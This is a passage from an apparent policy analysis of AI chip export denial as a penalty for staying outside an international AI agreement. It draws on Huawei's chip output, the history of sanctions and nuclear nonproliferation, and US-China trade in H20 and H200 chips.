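These gaps reflect other factors besides denial. Some Chinese developers would probably trail the leading American ones even if they could buy all the chips they wanted, and they might trail by more if they couldn't learn from American models through distillation.

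### What substitute computing costs

The extra cost of substitutes gives another estimate of the loss. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes costs $20,000. The B300 does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic, so each dollar spent on it buys about 3.4 times as much. For work limited by memory speed, the two chips may offer equal value. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, which adds costs beyond the purchase price. Developers can still train models on these chips, but at a higher cost.

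Suppose a country with a $4 trillion economy, about the size of India's, wants as much computing as 100,000 Nvidia B300s provide. The B300s would cost $4 billion. Matching them would take 675,000 Huawei chips, which would cost $13.5 billion. Over four years of use, the extra $9.5 billion comes to about $2.4 billion a year, or 0.06 percent of GDP. That is less than the tariff in Nordhaus's example. The country would lose at most this extra amount, because it could go without if the computing were worth less than the Huawei chips cost.

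However, the country probably couldn't buy so many Huawei chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of this model in 2026, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Outsiders other than China can therefore hardly buy the nearest substitute for Nvidia's chips at any price.

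Renting is another option if the members of the agreement allow it. In late November 2026, renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index that The Business Times cites. A year of round-the-clock use at that rate costs about $63,000, more than the chip itself. Some of this covers electricity, buildings and staff, but a state allowed to rent chips but not buy them would still pay heavily. The rental price had fallen 7 percent in about a month, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Cutting off one large buyer may therefore make computing cheaper for others.

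### How much computing China has

China is the only likely outsider with a large AI chip industry of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide as much computing as 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. China gets more computing from foreign data centres than Huawei's output will provide. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that China is renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The article appeared in October, before the United States restricted large rentals.

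Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated one-fourteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings can use, then combine this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate what is inside. They conclude that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones are running there, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

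Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its cost so far at $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing, including buildings and power equipment.

Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, using the full gigawatt would take chips equivalent to nearly half a million H100s, more than half of what Huawei will make this year. China can supply the electricity and the buildings, but filling one such site would leave far fewer chips for everyone else.

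### Why running models needs so many chips

A developer trains a model once but has to run it for every user. At half its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Serving the public could then occupy the whole site for as long as people kept using the model.

To see why, suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token, a word or part of a word, and performs two operations per parameter. If 700 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the model must perform 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If a tenth of that goes to useful work, the service needs about 81,000 H100s, equivalent to Horinger's entire capacity. The number of users is realistic, since Tao reports an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI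 by the end of June 2026. The other figures are assumptions. If longer tasks increased token use tenfold, the service would need 810,000 H100s, equivalent to nearly all of Huawei's output for the year.

A country with a million users would need only about 120 H100s to serve them at the lower rate, but training the model would take the same number of operations however many users the country has. A shortage of chips therefore limits the use of AI mainly in populous countries, while small countries are more likely to be unable to train a model.

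A shortage of fast memory makes running a model even harder. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token of an answer, although one reading can serve many users. Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory for all its chips, so it designed two versions of the Ascend 950. One has slower memory and processes users' requests, which takes more arithmetic and less reading from memory. The other has faster memory and produces the answers, but it was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

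Chinese analysts quoted by Tao disagree somewhat about how much the halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments matters. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, thinks Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says the halt will force companies that had planned to run models on H200s to revise their plans. Both may be right, since domestic chips can run the models but there may be too few of them to replace the missing H200s quickly.

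### Which outsiders would lose most

China's economic loss looks fairly modest on the published growth estimates. The IMF economists expect China to gain about as much from AI as the world on average. If AI adds 0.4 percent a year to China's GDP, falling from four months behind to nine would cost it 0.17 percent of GDP, or about $33 billion a year. Losing foreign computing could cost more if it also limited how many people could use Chinese models.

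The military loss could matter more to Beijing but is much harder to estimate. A company that gets a tool six months late loses roughly six months of the profit from it. A military's loss depends on what its rivals have and whether it faces them in a crisis during those months. A six-month lag in finding software flaws may do no harm in a quiet year but leave a power grid open to attack in a war. An outsider denied these inputs also still has considerable capabilities. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

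A Gulf state has few residents to serve, so its loss would come mainly from data centres it couldn't build. The American deal with Qatar covers up to 300,000 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $12 billion, more than 5 percent of Qatar's yearly GDP. But if the deal fell through, investors could put the money elsewhere and lose only the difference in returns. At hypothetical returns of 12 percent a year from the data centres and 7 percent from the next-best investment, the loss would be $600 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. American companies could own up to two-thirds of the chips, so much of the loss would fall on them rather than Qatar. A Gulf government that sees AI as its future after oil might still value the data centres well above their immediate profits.

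India and Brazil have no domestic substitute for Nvidia. They can download the best open-weight models, but they need chips to run them for hundreds of millions of people. The IMF economists' scenario of limited access fits them best. A 1 percent loss would cost India about $40 billion a year by the tenth year. That is a larger penalty than the tariff in Nordhaus's example, though it would take years to reach full size. An agreement that withheld chips but let these countries rent computing or buy access to hosted models would cost them less.

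For a low-income country with few data centres, losing chip imports might change very little at first. Belfield expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training, so such a country couldn't train frontier models even if it could import chips. Its businesses would mostly use models hosted abroad, and they would be affected if members of the agreement withheld those. The IMF economists find that only 26 percent of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 60 percent in advanced economies. In the high-growth case, low-income countries gain just 2.7 percent of GDP over the decade, so losing 1 percentage point would remove more than a third of the gain.

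The same study finds that better institutions and digital infrastructure would raise output in poorer countries, though these countries would still trail richer ones. Chips are of little use without electricity, training and internet access, so an agreement meant to attract low-income members might offer help with these along with the chips.

### How the loss changes over time

A tariff starts to cost a state outside the agreement money as soon as it takes effect. The harm from losing access to new chips builds up more slowly, because the state can keep using the chips it already has.

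In this invented example, a state has 100 units of computing when its suppliers cut it off, and a tenth of its chips fail each year. Local manufacturers add 5 units in the first year, 10 in the second, 15 in the third, and so on. With open access, its computing would have grown by 50 percent a year. The last column shows how much earlier the state would have had the same amount of computing if it had kept its access.

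| Years after the cut-off | Computing without access | Computing with access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 150 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 101 | 338 | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 125 | 759 | 4.5 years |

The state's total computing falls a little and then recovers, but the state keeps falling further behind unless its own stock of computing also grows by 50 percent a year. If the economic benefits of AI grew in step with computing and added 0.4 percent to GDP each year, the loss would rise from about 0.45 percent of GDP after one year to 1.8 percent after five. This probably overstates the loss, because better algorithms and new open-weight models would help the state get more from the same chips.

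China's shortage may worsen before it eases. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, a third of the total, depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile will run out this year. Chinese memory production is growing quickly. Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory, compared with what Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. These changes nearly cancel out, so Huawei's output would grow but remain tiny beside Nvidia's.

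Supplying China with even one older chip model could make up for several years of this shortage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so China would still gain substantially from regaining access at any point this decade.

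## When the stakes of frontier AI outweigh the penalty

Losing 1 percent of GDP would probably cost a state far more than safety inspections would. A government might still stay outside an AI agreement if it thought unrestricted frontier AI would give it a military or political advantage worth more than the lost GDP.

### The decision to join

A state joins if the following inequality holds:

P + S > C + V

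Each term is a yearly sum of money.

- **P** is the penalty. It is what the state would lose in permitted uses of AI because members withheld inputs, and it counts only inputs that joining would restore.
- **S** is the safety the state gains through its own decision to join. It leaves out the safety that comes from other members' restraint, which the state enjoys anyway.
- **C** is the cost of following the rules, such as delays and the exposure of trade secrets.
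- **V** is the strategic value of unrestricted frontier AI. It is what the state could gain from activities that the rules forbid, using the inputs it would still have outside.

The table applies this to two invented states, with figures in billions of dollars a year. The middle power has a $2 trillion economy and imports all its AI chips. The great power has a $20 trillion economy, makes some chips itself and has a rival at the frontier. In the "later" rows, AI has become more powerful, so the penalty is three times as large and the strategic value six times as large.

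| | P | S | C | V | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power, now | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Middle power, later | 30 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| Great power, now | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Great power, later | 180 | 20 | 30 | 240 | −70 |

The great power no longer wants to join, because the strategic value rises by $200 billion while its penalty rises by only $120 billion. The same growth rates make joining more attractive to the middle power, which could do little with its freedom from the rules. The table keeps S and C fixed for simplicity, but more powerful AI would probably be more dangerous, which would raise S, and any delay would cost more, which would raise C.

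### Whether the penalty or the prize grows faster

A climate club doesn't have this problem, because the cost of cutting emissions doesn't rise with the value of trade. If American trade doubled in value, the $52.3 billion incentive in Nordhaus's example would roughly double too, while the $8.2 billion cost of joining would stay the same. The founders can also ask for less. Some regions stayed out at a carbon price of $100, even with a 10 percent tariff, but the founders could lower the price to $50. An AI agreement can become more demanding even if its rules stay the same. A state gives up little by forgoing large training runs if the resulting models would only help people write better emails, but it gives up a great deal if they could find flaws in a rival's weapons.

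The penalty for staying outside the agreement grows with AI's contribution to the economy and with the delay that denial causes. The strategic value of staying outside depends more on what a state could build alone and which rivals it faces. A country that can't train a frontier model without imported chips gains little from being free to try, however powerful AI becomes. A country that relies on an ally for its defence may also have less use for a military lead of its own.

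For a great power with a rival, the stakes of frontier AI could rise suddenly. A small lead might be decisive if it let one side disable the other's nuclear forces, or if AI sped up AI research so much that the follower never caught up. If AI instead spreads like electricity, raising output widely without giving anyone a lasting military edge, the penalty for staying outside the agreement could grow faster than the stakes, and denial would become a stronger reason to join over time.

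Denial can also shrink the prize. If a chip shortage cut V in the table's last row from $240 billion to $120 billion, the great power would be $50 billion better off joining.

But a government can decide who gets its scarce chips. Training a model occupies chips for a limited time, unlike running it for the public, so a government could put a strategic project first and make consumers wait. Denial would then hurt the civilian economy more than the project the agreement most needs to stop. Protecting the project this way would be harder if frontier research needed more chips than a share of the national supply could provide.

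### What sanctions have achieved

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, finds that they succeed about a third of the time. It gives each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. In the 2007 edition, which Barbara Oegg co-wrote, about half of the attempts to win modest policy changes succeeded, compared with about 30 percent of attempts to weaken a target's military or win other major changes. Giving up unrestricted frontier AI would surely be a major change for a great power.

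The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a third was much too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that the 1990 edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to force and found no evidence in another eight that the target had conceded. He didn't count six as economic sanctions and judged the last three too unclear to classify.

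Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions could work alone, while the original study examined whether they helped. Pape's stricter test suits a club that relies only on denial. The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort, so it is more like the cases he excluded.

Neither count includes the threats that worked best. A government that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions start, and researchers may never hear of the threat. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that the United States won larger concessions in disputes that ended at the threat stage than in those where it imposed sanctions. A club with known penalties might likewise have most of its effect on states that join promptly and never face them.

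Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), explains why rivals concede less than allies. Suppose sanctions would cost a state $20 billion and complying would cost it $5 billion. The state would comply if the demand came from an ally, but it may fear that giving in to a rival would strengthen that rival and invite further demands. If it expects those demands to cost another $30 billion, it is better off enduring the sanctions.

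Governments are more willing to sanction rivals, even though rivals are less likely to concede, because a government will accept a loss if its rival loses more. American chip policy seems to fit this pattern closely. The United States is most eager to deny chips to China, the country least likely to sign an agreement in response. India or the United Arab Emirates would probably concede more, but threatening them could damage relationships that Washington values.

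### States that built the bomb and states that stopped

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of governments weighing foreign penalties against a strategic gain. In the 1970s South Korea and Pakistan both wanted the means to build them. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea dropped the purchase in 1976. A bomb could not have made up for the loss of American protection, at least for years.

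Pakistan had no comparable protector, and its main rival, India, had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led the country, said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to in order to get a bomb. The United States cut off most aid in 1990, but Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

India's own experience is a closer parallel to denying AI inputs. After its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what others could buy. India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested again in 1998, but its power reactors later ran short of uranium. In 2008, 34 years after the first test, the suppliers agreed to let India import nuclear fuel and technology for civilian use. India accepted inspections of its civilian reactors but kept its weapons and never joined the treaty.

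Some states did give up their programmes, though it is often hard to tell how much sanctions contributed. Libya renounced its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions, but also after the invasion of Iraq and the interception of a ship carrying uranium enrichment equipment. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. It was under heavy sanctions over apartheid, but Cuban troops were also leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the weapons had become less useful, which lowered V in the inequality.

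Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains much of this record. Miller finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. The states that depended most on the United States had the most to lose and never began, so sanctions fell mostly on those that depended on it least.

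The nuclear precedent suggests that the threat of denial could sway middle powers but is less likely to sway China, whose frontier programme is well under way. States may find frontier AI even harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because its civilian and military uses share so many inputs. A country can forgo a bomb and still run nuclear power stations, but a model that helps a company write software may also help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

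### The American chips that China kept out

China has already turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025 Washington lifted a three-month-old ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were sending companies notices discouraging its use. The notices fell short of an outright ban and were strictest about government and security work, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Biden administration officials had estimated that running advanced models without the H20 would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much.

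In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. According to GDN Online, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each. But in January 2026 Chinese customs authorities said H200s couldn't enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) shows that Nvidia had still sold none in late February.

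Beijing relented slightly in the summer, planning to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports. The United States had licensed each approved company to buy many more, reportedly up to 100,000. Most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

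In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales of this chip generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), so it isn't clear that Beijing caused the halt.

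China's loss can be roughly estimated. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, so an allowance of 100,000 chips each would total 1 million. If Beijing admitted 200,000, it kept out 800,000. If each of those would have been worth $20,000 more to its buyer than it cost, the loss would be $16 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of China's yearly GDP. It would be smaller if companies could use some of the chips abroad.

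The $20,000 is a guess and could well be too low. By the end of October, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or over $100,000 a chip. Even so, the episode shows only that Beijing would accept a fairly small loss, not what it would do if the penalty were ten times as large or if the United States offered its newest chips. Washington also didn't ask China to accept any AI safety rules in return.

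### Self-reliance, bargaining or security

Beijing has given few public reasons, and the most common explanation is that it wants to protect its own chipmakers. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Bloomberg in 2025 that China seemed to be creating a captive market just large enough to absorb Huawei's supply, while letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs. Beijing's later handling of the H200 fits this explanation well. Officials wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips but would allow some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weaker. Analysts in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, also saw the July approvals as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

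Beijing may also have been holding out for a better offer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters in January that China thought the United States was desperate to sell and would make concessions in exchange for import approvals. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought Beijing wanted to dismantle American technology controls more broadly, and was testing how much it could get before Trump's planned visit in April. But large-scale approval hadn't come by November, so the visit can't be the whole explanation.

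Chinese officials have also said they fear sabotage. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track H20s or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a back door, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, so the fear had some basis. This fear would explain why the H20 notices were strictest about government work, though it explains less well why officials later let leading AI laboratories train models on H200s.

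These motives can coexist, but they would call for different offers. If Beijing mainly wants self-reliance, access to chips will tempt it less each year as Huawei improves. If it is bargaining, a larger offer might work, perhaps including chipmaking equipment, which members would be very reluctant to sell. Security fears are a particular problem for Belfield's plan because the electronic certificates that would let members switch off a defector's chips are exactly what worried the Chinese regulator.

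China's refusal covers only some American hardware. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card in 2026, at a total list price of over $35 billion. When Washington tightened export rules for five other countries in November, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned the move as economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing may be willing to let its companies use American chips, as long as its own data centres don't come to depend on them.

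### When a state wants limits on everyone

The analysis so far assumes that states want unrestricted frontier AI, but a government that expects to lose control of it may not. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join a halt once they understand the danger, with economic sanctions for those that need more persuading. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, but consider this worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction. For a government that agreed with them, S could be larger than V. The strategic value minus the danger would then be negative, and the state might join even without a penalty.

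Whether it is negative can depend on what the other great power does. Suppose two powers each choose between accepting limits and racing. A lone racer gains an advantage worth $150 billion a year, and its rival loses the same amount. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also risks an accident that would cost each power $2 trillion, with a yearly chance of 10 percent if one races and 12 percent if both do. The table shows one power's expected result, in billions of dollars.

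| | Rival accepts limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This power accepts limits | 0 | −350 |
| This power races | −50 | −240 |

Racing makes this power $50 billion worse off if the rival accepts limits, but $110 billion better off if the rival races. In the second case, the rival's racing already creates most of the danger, and restraint would only leave this power behind.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers to hunt the stag if he can trust the others to stay. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China has this structure. They point out that many people can use the same AI model at once, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. This argument is more convincing for commerce than for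 military advantage, which two countries can't both have over each other. In the example, limits are attractive only because the danger is so large.

A less worried government, which put a lone racer's risk of the accident at only 5 percent, would expect to gain $50 billion by racing while its rival accepted limits. To change its mind, denial would have to cost it more than $50 billion plus the cost of following the rules. Racing and accepting limits break even at a risk of 7.5 percent.

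No government can measure the risk that precisely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That chance is long-run, not annual, and many governments may be less worried than those researchers. Even two governments that put the risk at 10 percent would each want proof that the other was keeping to the limits, because restraint costs $350 billion instead of $240 billion if the rival is racing.

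## What denial costs the states that impose it

If a penalty costs members a lot, outsiders may expect them to abandon it. Nordhaus's clubs largely avoid this problem because a low tariff raises members' income, whereas refusing to sell chips usually lowers it.

### A tariff, an export tax and a ban

Suppose a supplier state's firms make a chip for $10,000 and sell a million a year to outsiders at $20,000, for a profit of $10 billion. The government taxes each exported chip $5,000, and the price abroad rises to $25,000. If outsiders have no good substitute, they might still buy 900,000. The firms' profit falls to $9 billion, but the treasury collects $4.5 billion, so the country is $3.5 billion better off. Under a ban, the firms lose the $10 billion and the treasury collects nothing.

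The table adds a 10 percent tariff on $20 billion of imports, with the same proportions as the earlier shirt example.

| | Change in the supplier state's income ($bn) | Outsiders' loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% import tariff | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| Export tax of $5,000 a chip | +3.5 | 4.8 |
| Export ban | −10 | 25 |

The $25 billion estimate is based on the assumption that each $5,000 increase in price would keep reducing sales by 100,000 chips, which implies that a few buyers would have paid almost $70,000 for a chip. The ban hurts outsiders about five times as much as the tax and also stops them from getting the chips. A government might well want both effects, but it has to pay for them.

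The export tax makes the country richer only because competition between its firms had kept the price below what outsiders would pay. Nvidia has much less competition, and it reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that margin, an H200 sold for $27,000 would bring in about $20,000 more than it costs to make. If Nvidia already charges the most profitable price, a tax mostly moves money from its shareholders to the treasury.

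The economist Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that an export tax has the same effect as a tariff if each covers all goods at the same rate. A country ultimately pays for its imports with its exports, so taxing either one taxes the exchange. Suppose a country sells chips and buys oil, and a chip is worth 100 barrels abroad. Under a 25 percent tariff, a trader who swaps a chip for oil pays the value of 20 barrels in duty and keeps 80. Under a 25 percent export tax, the trader pays the same amount when the chip leaves and can buy 80 barrels with the rest.

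An export tax on chips alone isn't equivalent to a general tariff, but it can exploit market power in a similar way. It might suit Taiwan, which buys only a small share of global exports but makes most of the world's advanced chips. The United States would find such a tax harder to impose, because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### When chips are scarce

The loss is $10 billion only if nobody else wants the chips. If factories are already working at full capacity and buyers in member states would pay $19,000 for each chip that outsiders can no longer have, the ban costs only $1 billion. It would then also give AI companies in member states a million more chips, so some of those companies may lobby for it. In 2025 Microsoft backed the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China.

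Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, of which $2.4 billion, or 2 percent, came from licensed sales to China. It expected $130 billion in the following quarter, with none from China (Wraight 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies could cost more. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. At its average margin, Nvidia would lose $33 billion to $46 billion in gross profit, a little over 0.1 percent of American GDP. But Kress said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. If the customers in that backlog take the chips instead, the loss could be close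 to zero.

The H20 ban in April 2025 hurt Nvidia more because it had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It also couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, for which it forecast total revenue of about $45 billion. With months of notice, Nvidia could have avoided some of these losses by using the factory time for chips it could sell elsewhere.

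The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales to China possible, treats domestic scarcity as a reason to refuse a licence. An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. The sales also can't use foundry capacity that would otherwise supply American buyers. The exporter can't ship more than half as much of a product to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

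These conditions favour exports when refusing them would be most expensive. During a shortage, the exporter can't honestly sign the certificate, but a refusal costs little because someone else will buy the chips. When supply is plentiful, the exporter can sign, and every refusal loses a sale. The rule allows for normal lead times, which may explain how Nvidia could sell H200s to China while newer chips had a backlog.

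The penalty for staying outside an AI agreement would have to last through both shortages and gluts of chips. Member states that found denial easy in 2026 might find it much harder once new factories had opened and their chipmakers were looking for customers.

### The H20 and the H200

American policy on sales to China has changed direction several times since April 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
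| April 2025 | Washington requires licences for the H20, which halts sales to China |
| July 2025 | It assures Nvidia that it will grant the licences |
| August 2025 | It asks for 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to H200 sales, with 25 percent going to the government |
| January 2026 | The H200 rule replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review |
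| November 2026 | A new rule restricts data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill |

The US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that its H20 chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. That risk hadn't obviously changed three months later, when the administration "quietly reversed its policy", as Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 had been part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before the reversal, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was arguing that American sales would hold back Huawei. The trade deal is therefore the best-documented reason for the reversal, though commercial pressure also favored it.

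The 15 percent share is hard to explain as a security measure, because it would have given the treasury money without making an H20 any less useful in a supercomputer.

Officials defended the H200 decision on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Buyers must screen their customers, and the exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places.

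The US government also wanted revenue. The rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, while chips shipped to China from elsewhere still face a presumption of refusal. Nvidia's chips come mainly from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States first to qualify for review. Technopolis News reports that this route let the government collect a 25 percent import tariff, which in effect taxed the chips' export to China.

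The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster. But in July 2026 he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was keeping most of the chips out, so the United States had earned little from weakening its denial.

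Security is a more convincing explanation for the November 2026 rule, which covers computing power that Chinese companies could rent abroad but not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Politics may have influenced the timing, since Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. Trump was also expecting to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, and a new restriction could have given him something to trade, though there is no public sign that he offered it.

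Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China the same week, although Washington still allowed them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". A supplier that fears tighter rules may therefore give up legal sales.

These reversals could persuade an outsider to wait. In the earlier example, an agreement's obligations cost a state $8 billion a year, and going without chips costs it $20 billion. If the state expects the suppliers to give way after three months, as Washington did over the H20, waiting has a one-time cost of $5 billion, and it would be better off refusing the obligations.

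Washington has been more consistent about the best chips. It has barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced data-centre chips to China since October 2022, under two presidents, and the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls. China could reasonably expect to regain access to older chips without conceding anything on AI safety, but it has much less reason to expect access to the newest ones.

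### Chips for rare earths

China has its own goods to withhold. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these elements. They include dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The next month Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it didn't have enough magnets.

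At the end of September 2025, the United States issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on companies on its export blacklists to any firm they own at least half of. The rule was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying restricted goods through subsidiaries. In October, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. They added five elements and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

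The two suspensions now end on the same day.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's export restrictions on 16 US entities | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| China's near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
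| China's licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |

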